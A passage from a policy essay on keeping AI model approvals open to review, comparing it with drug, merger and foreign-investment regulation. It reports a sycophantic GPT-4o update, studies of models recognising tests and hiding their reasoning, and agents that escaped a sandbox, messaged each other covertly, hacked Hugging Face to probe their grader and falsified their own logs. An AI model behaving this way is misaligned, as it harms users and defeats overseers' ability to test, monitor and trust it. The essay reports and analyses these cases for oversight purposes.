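A full review starting on launch day would have kept Fable 5 off the market until 9 July, eight days after it actually returned. But customers would not have lost a model overnight after they had begun to build on it.

### The power to act and the duty to explain

Critics who disagree about AI regulation objected to how the government intervened. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who both distrust Anthropic's regulatory strategy, wrote that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" without saying when or why it might drop. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they expect companies to deliberately delay new models as a result. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who has backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight complained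 that the administration had chosen its "fastest and least answerable instrument".

The policy analyst Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares the export order with a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refusal to approve a drug. The FDA may reject a drug only for reasons listed in statute, and it must explain them in writing. The company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball argues that this procedure protects companies from officials they have angered, though he does not want an FDA for AI. Anthropic had angered many officials. The Pentagon had blacklisted it that spring after a contract dispute, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order.

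The counterargument is that someone had to be able to act after release, which the executive order's review did not cover. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for Congress to write a better law would have left it open to anyone who found it. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the episode as a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument", probably because no other was available. Anthropic does not dispute that government should have the power to intervene. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that government should be able to block a model when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks.

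This reply is a fair defence of acting quickly on 12 June, but it does not explain why officials stayed silent afterwards. Once the new classifier was in place, they could have published what they had feared and why the repair satisfied them, with little risk of helping an attacker. Other developers would then have known what to fix before their own launches. Instead, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

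## What evidence about an AI system appears only after release?

After about two days with Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a flaw that thousands of hours of testing had missed. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. Some failures are so rare that they appear only when a great many people use a system. Users and other companies find ways to get more out of a model without retraining it. The world around the model changes, and researchers develop better tests and run them on models already in use.

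### Failures too rare for testing

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, and its developer runs 100,000 test conversations before release. If p is the chance of the fault in one conversation and n is the number of tests, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095

The developer therefore has about a 9.5% chance of discovering the fault. In a billion conversations, the same fault would be expected to occur 1,000 times. A popular product can reach that volume quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had only one conversation a week, spread evenly over time, they would have a million conversations every 20 minutes.

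If n tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the failure rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3 when p is small. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

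Both calculations are valid only if the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations people will have, which they never are. Testers write prompts to provoke failures they have already thought of, and they often reuse those prompts from one model to the next. Users bring long conversation histories, unusual files and problems that no tester imagined.

Suppose a fault affects one in a thousand very long conversations and no others. If one conversation in a thousand is that long, the fault's overall rate is one in a million. A developer that tests only short conversations will never see it, even after a billion tests. A tester who suspects long conversations has a 95% chance of finding it within about 3,000 of them. Knowing where to look can therefore help more than running more tests, and developers often learn this from a release. Similarly, a drug trial with a few thousand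 patients may not reveal a rare side effect.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. A plausible but wrong answer about a medicine could occur 1,000 times without anyone reporting it.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Tests can also miss a common fault if nobody measures it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

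By Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

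A larger trial might have produced the same misleading result with more confidence. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on such ratings, along with users' preferences and habits. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

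OpenAI said it fully recognised only after the release how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made flattery more dangerous than it would have been in a coding tool. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Reversing the decision was comparatively easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

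### More ability from the same model

A model's weights can stay the same while its abilities grow. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its original training: tools such as web browsers, better prompts, programs that organise the model's work, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and small amounts of extra training. It estimated that getting the same improvement from the original training would have taken more than five times as much computing power for most of the methods, and more than 20 times for some. The models behind those figures are long out of date, but the review established that a test result describes a model together with the tools, prompts and other methods used with it.

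Later measurements on fixed models show the same effect:

- Tools: OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model scored 88.9% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, and 98.4% when it could write and run programs.
- Computing time and prompting: Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made a model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30.
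- Computing time: GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 91.9% in its "ultra" mode on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8% at another setting, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

A gain of three percentage points cut Sol's failures by more than a quarter, from 11.2% of tasks to 8.1%. The developers knew about these gains when they published the scores. It is harder for a reviewer to account for a tool that someone else builds six months later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier models, because what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems that others connect it to.

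### When the world changes around a model

Some evidence appears only after release because it depends on the conditions in which a system is used. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the data a system receives can drift from its training data, and that people change their behaviour in response to its answers. People also use systems in ways their makers never intended, as when users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.

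A change in the world can make a model safer, too. A model that is good at breaking into a program becomes less dangerous once the program's maker fixes the flaw that the model exploits. The same skill adds less danger once attackers can get it from a free model, much as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. A rule for reopening decisions would therefore sometimes lead to looser restrictions if it let developers as well as critics submit evidence.

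### Better tests, and models that recognise them

Once OpenAI had written tests for sycophancy, it could run them on its older models and learn something new about products that had not changed. Better tests are especially valuable if the old ones made models look better than they were. There is reason to think some did, because models can often detect when someone is testing them.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both used clues that many safety tests contained at the time, though a better-disguised test might not have.

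Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions, such as a model hiding information from the people it works for. Models took fewer of these actions when their reasoning included the idea that they were in a test than when it did not.

If a model can recognise tests, a clean result before release may mean either that it behaves well in general or that it behaves well only when tested. More tests of the same recognisable kind cannot distinguish between the two. The rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible failure rate after a run of tests with no failures, gives false reassurance here because it applies only to the failure rate in tests. The problem is greatest for tests of how a model chooses to behave. It matters less when a model solves a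 hard problem, because the model has shown it has the ability whether or not it believed it was being tested.

Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this check may become less reliable. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the company had described its new GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable". According to the letter, the model showed signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of being monitored.

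### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off or reduced many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

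On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking problem without internet access. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible to solve. Agents stuck on them discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in five days. They also found a way onto the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

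METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers illegitimately, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led the company to discover that its own agents were involved, and it announced this two days later.

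This case involved two of the sources of late evidence. The agents had much more computing time than usual, and by pooling their discoveries they reached goals that METR says they could not have reached alone. A test of one agent at a time would have missed this. The agents also thought constantly about how they would be graded, and some learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Reviewers who rely on such records to judge a model need to know that agents can falsify them.

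### What OpenAI learned about a model already on sale

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, one day after the test began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Some of the agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as OpenAI's most powerful public model at the time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main break-in to an unreleased research model, but adds that Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. In the system card for GPT-5.6, its published report on the model's risks, OpenAI had said that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. That was one of its reasons for rating the model's hacking ability High rather than Critical, the top level. The break-in gave OpenAI a reason to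 check whether a group of Sol agents could carry out attacks that a single agent could not, although it does not prove the rating wrong, because Sol did not carry out the whole attack.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the hacking skills measured in tests of models such as Sol "do apply in real-world settings". It later built a new test of how often a model compromises the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This result, from a better test of an existing model, supports leaving Sol on sale, but it comes from the company selling the model. A fault that is a hundred times rarer also takes a hundred times as many tests to observe.

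OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some training and tightened security around its experiments. On 28 July it promised to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Neither its July statement nor its August summary reports a decision on whether GPT-5.6 should remain available, or on what terms. When OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and a smaller model in August, it kept the same safeguards, and the July versions stayed in use in its coding and office products. The company may have reconsidered the release privately, but if so, it has not made its reasons public.

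The evidence kept growing after the first disclosure. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that people had thought one or two agents were involved until METR reported on 26 August that there were about 700. In September Blumenthal cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked why the company had released Astra so soon after the incident, but did not ask it to withdraw GPT-5.6. A 30-day challenge period for GPT-5.6 would have closed on 8 August, 18 days before METR published its report.

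### Could longer testing have found it?

Some of this evidence was available before release. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before it was released. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the general release of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. In both cases the company needed to act on a warning it already had, and more days of testing would have helped only if somebody had used them to investigate that warning.

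A longer review would help more when testers run out of time. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly check the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). More time could have let it finish the check. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks spent attacking that model's safeguards, and even more of that testing would not have revealed what customers would later build with the model.

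Evidence from real use is also often poor. Vadlamani and colleagues describe it as noisy and incomplete, and they note that a model can look unsafe because people used it incorrectly. When faults are rare, most of an automatic monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose there were 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. A monitor that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

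Even a careful investigation leaves gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. The Decoder reported that the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Legal deadlines for incident reports can bring in evidence sooner, but someone still has to work out what it means.

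People can also disagree about complete evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms were more common for Black defendants. The developer replied that the program was fair by a different measure, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Both sides relied on the same data, and a court could not have decided which measure to use by collecting more of it.

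## What does a fixed deadline gain, and what does it cost?

The main argument against making an approval final is that important evidence about an AI system often emerges after its release. But a decision that can always change has drawbacks too, which is why Congress has set time limits on challenges to many government decisions.

### The case for finality

A fixed deadline for challenges helps people plan around a decision. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on an approved model wants to know that the model will still be available next year, and so do investors in the company that sells it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued in the Supreme Court case *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024) that late lawsuits upset the plans of agencies and businesses that have long operated under existing rules.

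Finality would give AI customers less security than that, because a developer could still change or retire a hosted model. Fable 5's customers also suffered in June largely because they lost the model overnight. A reopening rule could keep approvals open to review and still prevent such sudden losses through advance notice, a transition period or limits on the dangerous use alone.

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose an authority approves 20 models a year and keeps every approval open to review. After five years it has 100 open approvals. If one in ten draws a serious petition each year, and each petition takes 30 working days to answer, answering them takes 300 working days a year, which is more than a full-time reviewer works.

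A deadline saves that time by shutting out all late evidence, however serious. An authority could save much of it without a deadline by quickly dismissing weak petitions and no longer reviewing models that hardly anyone uses. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Corner Post* that new challengers will not always win and that judges can often rely on earlier rulings to deal with them.

Companies have more to fear from an official who can reopen an approval at any time, because he can threaten to do so to extract unrelated favours. The letter that ended the suspension of Fable 5 left such a threat in place. But a final approval would not have protected Anthropic in June, since the Commerce Department acted under export law. Under a deadline, an official can also demand concessions before approval, in return for signing on time. Written reasons and a right of appeal, which drug companies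 already have, would protect AI companies more directly.

Finality also stops people from reopening old disputes. Staff leave, companies delete records, and the losing side may try again each time the administration changes. These are good reasons to reject a second petition based on the same evidence, but weaker reasons to reject one based on evidence that did not exist the first time, such as the university team's discovery about the invented model Heron. The parties will still argue about what counts as new, as North Carolina did when it cited a later court decision to challenge an old air-pollution rule.

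### Foreign investment: closed unless someone misled the reviewers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, offers something close to a final decision. It examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The process therefore takes at most 120 days, unless the parties withdraw and file again.

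The committee's regulations include a subpart headed "Finality of Action", as listed in Lexaris' *31 CFR Part 800*. Once the committee tells the parties in writing that it has finished, they have a safe harbour, so the government will not normally use its foreign-investment powers against the same deal again. The regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile makes an exception if a party submitted false or misleading material information. Amendment notes to the statute, on CounselStack, extend the exception to parties that left out material information, including documents. The committee can also reopen a deal if a party materially breaches the conditions of its clearance and no other remedy is adequate.

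Filing is voluntary for most deals, and the safe harbour gives companies a reason to do it. If they do not file, the committee can still review the deal years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without filing, and in 2019 it agreed to sell the app under pressure from the committee. A voluntary review of AI models could likewise reward companies that take part by making its decisions final. The 30-day federal window for frontier models does not offer this protection.

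This trade-off would be worse for AI than for foreign acquisitions. A foreign buyer's identity, owners and plans exist on the day it files, so honest disclosure gives the committee much of what it needs. Relations with the buyer's country may worsen later, but that is only one of the relevant facts. Even an honest AI developer cannot disclose what outsiders will build around its model, so rules like those of CFIUS would have left Heron's approval closed in September.

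Conditions could change that outcome. If the authority had approved Heron on condition that its filter blocked attacks on water utilities, the September demonstration would be evidence of a breach. An authority can therefore keep some control over a closed decision by setting conditions on results as well as on the steps a developer must take. The authority would still have to foresee the kind of harm, and a developer might refuse to promise a result that nobody can guarantee.

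### Mergers: thirty days and no immunity

Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If either agency asks for more information, the wait normally continues until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. The companies may then merge unless a court stops them. However, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which created the waiting period, expressly allows the government to sue later even if it did nothing during the wait.

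Facebook, now Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC let both purchases through, though Parameter says it approved them. In 2020 the commission sued, arguing that Meta had bought the two companies to crush competition, and later sought to make Meta sell them.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case. He had decided early on that the FTC must prove an unlawful monopoly at the time of the 2025 trial, according to TechYes, and by then TikTok had become a major competitor. Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) quotes him describing apps "surging and receding" in a market whose boundaries the FTC had understandably struggled to define. The litigation had lasted nearly five years and spanned three administrations (Lima-Strong, *Key Excerpts*, 2025).

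Meta had no immunity, but delay still helped it because the government had to prove its case in a market that had changed a great deal since the purchases. The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal. Its spokesman argued that Meta's market power had been "on full display" in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026).

An AI authority would face the same choice of date. Suppose it reopens an approval after five years, when attackers can get better help from free models. If it must show that the model adds danger at that point, it will probably lose. That test is right for deciding whether the model can stay on sale, but wrong for deciding whether the developer should pay for damage in the second year, when the model did add danger. A law that leaves decisions open needs to specify which date counts for each purpose.

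Merger law also allows a company to be ordered to undo a merger years later, when doing so is harder. Meta had owned Instagram for more than eight years when the FTC sued. An AI developer can withdraw a hosted model in hours, but if the decision comes late, customers may have spent years building on the model, and replacing it can be expensive for them.

### Six years to sue the government

Someone who wants a court to overturn a federal agency's decision generally has six years to sue, unless Congress has set another limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) cites the Clean Water Act, which allows 120 days for certain challenges. The six years begin when the "right of action first accrues". Until 2024, most federal appeals courts counted from the day the agency's action became final when someone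 challenged a rule as a whole.

Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, opened in 2018. It objected to a Federal Reserve rule of July 2011 that capped the fee a bank can charge a merchant for a debit-card payment. The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, or 23 cents on a $40 sale, which the store considered higher than Congress had allowed. Under the usual reading, the time to sue had run out in July 2017, before the store opened. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the period begins when the agency's action injures the person who sues, so Corner Post, which had joined a lawsuit in 2021, was in time.

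The majority distinguished statutes of limitations, which normally run from the claimant's injury, from statutes of repose, which run from the defendant's act and can expire before anyone has suffered harm. Only a statute of repose gives the defendant a date after which nobody can sue. *Corner Post and 28 U.S.C. § 2401(a)* (2024), an article published by the Federalist Society, points out that some defendants will never have complete repose if the period starts at injury, because their act could injure someone new at any time.

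Suppose an authority approves Heron in March 2027 under a law with no time limit of its own, and the approval first injures a water utility in March 2034. Under *Corner Post*, the utility could sue until March 2040. A six-year statute of repose would have barred the suit after March 2033, a year before the injury.

Even in a timely lawsuit, the new evidence might be of little use. A court normally judges an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time, and an attack in 2034 may reveal little about whether the approval was reasonable in 2027. The utility would do better to ask the authority to reconsider and sue if the authority refuses. The Supreme Court mentioned this route but acknowledged that courts defer to an agency that declines to take new action, so a right to sue cannot replace a duty to reopen.

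Justice Jackson's dissent warned that the ruling would be "profoundly destabilizing for both Government and businesses", because newcomers could sue over old rules indefinitely. Justice Kavanaugh argued that the only useful remedy for Corner Post, one such newcomer, would be to cancel the fee rule nationwide. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could benefit even people who had challenged the rule and lost. The majority replied that regulations had never been entirely safe from late challenges, since a company could already contest an old rule when an agency enforced it against that company.

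Both sides agreed that Congress could change the law. Two bills introduced in July 2024 would have restored the earlier starting point for most challenges, but neither passed. Congress could also write a separate limit into an AI statute, so the *Corner Post* rule is only a default.

### The mifepristone litigation

Under the reopening doctrine, some courts also restart the time limit for challenging an old decision if the agency substantively reconsiders it. This gives a cautious agency a reason to avoid a thorough review, which could expose a decades-old approval to new lawsuits. The litigation over mifepristone, the main abortion pill in the United States, tested how far the doctrine goes.

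The FDA approved the drug in 2000. In 2002, opponents petitioned the agency to withdraw the approval, and it refused in March 2016. It also relaxed the conditions for using the drug that month, and in 2021 it decided to stop enforcing the in-person dispensing requirement. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued in November 2022, about eight months after the six-year period for challenging the 2016 refusal ended.

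The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the challenge to the original approval came too late. The plaintiffs argued that the later changes had reopened the approval. The court disagreed because the FDA had taken the approval as given and examined only the conditions of use. In the court's view, even a major amendment would reopen the approval only if it changed the basic scheme in a way that people "could not have reasonably anticipated". The judges also doubted that this reopening doctrine was valid, because the Supreme Court had questioned it in 2022.

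The challenges to the 2016 and 2021 changes were filed in time. The court thought the plaintiffs would probably win on the 2016 changes, partly because the FDA had not considered their combined effect. But the Supreme Court dismissed the case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue (standing). It did not rule on the time limit.

A deadline could apply just as unevenly to an AI approval. The original decision would become harder to challenge after six years, while each update that needed approval would start a new period for challenging that update alone. Critics might then be able to contest the latest change to a model but not the original decision that all the changes depend on.

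The time limit on outsiders does not bind the FDA, which is reviewing mifepristone again 26 years after approving it. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in a Louisiana court on 7 October, describes a study of about 100,000 women who took the drug and a comparison group of similar size. The agency expects results by mid-December and a report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the drug's special safety conditions. The filing also mentions the agency's powers to suspend an approval or change a label.

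The review shows how keeping a decision open to revision creates work. The FDA must consider hundreds of public comments and several petitions citing more than 170 articles. It already had the power to reconsider its 2023 decision on the safety conditions, but federal courts in Hawaii and Virginia have ordered it to do so, in lawsuits brought by people who consider those conditions too strict.

Louisiana wants tighter conditions, arguing that sending the pills by post undermines its abortion ban. In April 2026 the district court refused to impose interim changes and put the case on hold until the FDA finishes its review. In September a Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether the state had standing. A ruling for Louisiana would not take effect immediately, because the Supreme Court has blocked changes until the case returns to it (Perrone, 2026, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill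 will continue*).

Politics also affects the reopening. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the review after anti-abortion groups and their allies in Congress pushed for new restrictions, according to Perrone. The FDA has repeatedly reaffirmed that the drug is safe and effective. Opponents of abortion now object that the review is taking too long. The agency has given dates for its study and report but not for its final decision, so patients, manufacturers and opponents don't know when the matter will end.

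### What happens if the reviewer misses the deadline?

US chemicals law has used two opposite default rules. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency could extend the period to 180 days. If it did not act in time, the company could start production even though nobody had found the chemical safe.

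In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA must now make a finding about a new chemical's risks before production can begin. It can clear the chemical as "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" or impose restrictions. The review period is still 90 days, with a possible extension, but a company whose review runs late has to keep waiting. The agency generally refunds the fee and must still finish the review.

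An overloaded EPA therefore harms different people under each rule. Before 2016, the public was exposed to chemicals the agency had not had time to assess. Since then, late reviews have harmed manufacturers, and also customers when the new chemical would have replaced a more dangerous one. Having to refund the fee gives the agency some reason to finish on time, but the refund may be trivial compared with the sales a company loses.

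| Review | Usual period | If it ends without a decision | Can the government act later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals before 2016 | 90 days | Production may start | Yes |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | Production must wait | Yes |
| Large mergers | 30 days | The companies may merge | Yes, by suing |
| New drugs | 6 or 10 months | Sales must wait | Yes |
| AI models under OpenAI's proposal | Not specified | The developer may release | Not through the testing body, CAISI |

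A permissive default is less dangerous if the authority can intervene effectively afterwards. The EPA had the legal power to do so before 2016, but the burden of proof made that power hard to use. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate restriction. A legislature that lets AI models go on sale when a review runs late would need to make later intervention easier than it was for the EPA.

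### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

The best-known evidence comes from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, and the agency aims to decide most applications within a set time, now about ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Reviews became much faster after 1992, so patients got useful medicines sooner. The fees probably contributed as well as the deadlines, because they paid for more staff.

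In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined what happened to drugs approved close to those dates. The first author, Daniel Carpenter, later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*. The researchers studied drugs with active ingredients that the FDA had not approved before. They found that approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines once the 1992 law took effect. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

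| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number not withdrawn. An odds ratio of 5.5 means these odds were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. However, the confidence interval is very wide, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase to a very large one. Discontinuing a dosage form is also weak evidence of danger, since a manufacturer may do it for commercial reasons.

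Comparing drugs by how close they came to their own deadlines avoids much of the problem with comparing drugs from before and after 1992. Those drugs differ in many ways besides deadlines, because Congress and the FDA also created faster routes to approval. More than a quarter of new drug approvals since 1997 have used the fast-track designation, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

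FDA staff objected in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors. Such errors matter when serious events are rare. In an invented example, 100 drugs are approved just before their deadlines and 6 are later withdrawn, while 200 are approved at other times and 2 are withdrawn. The odds ratio is:

(6 ÷ 94) ÷ (2 ÷ 198) ≈ 6.3

If the researchers had put just two of the withdrawn drugs in the wrong group, the correct figure would be:

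(4 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 198) ≈ 2.1

Carpenter and his colleagues reanalysed corrected data and maintained that approvals just before deadlines were associated with later safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, suggested that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review.

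That explanation is plausible because the FDA usually follows its committees' advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, reports a strong correlation between the committees' recommendations and the FDA's decisions. When the FDA departs from their advice, it is usually more cautious than they were. If a deadline leaves too little time to consult experts or act on their doubts, the agency loses a useful check on its decisions.

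The link between deadlines and safety problems may instead reflect how difficult some drugs are to review. Difficult applications take longer, so they may pile up near the deadline, and difficult drugs may cause more problems however long they are studied. Researchers did not assign deadlines to drugs at random, so they cannot fully rule this out. The evidence for bunching near the deadline is stronger than the evidence for the link to safety. That link is credible, but the 2008 odds ratios are too uncertain to use as estimates of how much harm a deadline causes. The same review of research on the FDA describes the Carpenter findings as suggesting only "a potential link".

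The risk for AI depends on what a reviewer must do on the last day. Under the executive order's 30-day window, nobody has to approve anything, so there is no approval to rush. A law that required approval by a fixed date would put pressure on reviewers to rush, even if a missed deadline did not release the model automatically. An AI authority would need to be able to refuse approval for now, as the FDA can. It could also record which models it approved in the last days of a review and examine those first when new evidence arrived. If its approvals were final, it could not correct the mistakes it found.

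## How do drug regulators keep an approval open?

In the United States and the European Union, a regulator can change or end a drug's approval for as long as the drug is on sale. It often needs to, because the trials before approval usually involve no more than a few thousand patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 cases once two million people had taken the drug.

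Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail people and people on several other medicines, all of whom may receive the drug later. Some harms take longer to develop than a trial lasts, and others look like ordinary illness. A doctor is less likely to suspect a new medicine when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack than when a healthy young patient has sudden liver failure.

### How often approvals need changing

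*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and public safety alerts through February 2017, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of the 222 (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, so a short challenge period would have closed long before most of this evidence arrived.

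Of the 123 events, only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were alerts, so reopening a drug approval usually means changing what doctors know about the drug while it stays on sale. The number of events also depends on how closely the regulator monitors drugs. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told MDedge that the alerts were a sign the FDA was following new drugs well. A drug with no recorded events may be safe or may not have been studied much.

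Drugs approved close to a review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This supports Carpenter and his colleagues' earlier finding, with a more precise estimate for a broader set of events. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The difficulty of some drugs probably explains part of the link, because if haste were the only cause, the fastest reviews should have had the worst results.

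### From a report to a required study

Before approval, a company must show that its drug is safe and effective. Afterwards, the burden depends on what the FDA wants to do.

| Tool | Who must show what |
|---|---|
| Reports of harm | The company must report, but nobody has to show that the drug was the cause |
| Sentinel database | The FDA looks for evidence of harm itself |
| Required study | The FDA must find that easier sources of evidence are insufficient, and the company must then do the study |
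| Ordered label change | The FDA must identify new safety information, and the company must change the label or rebut the case for doing so |
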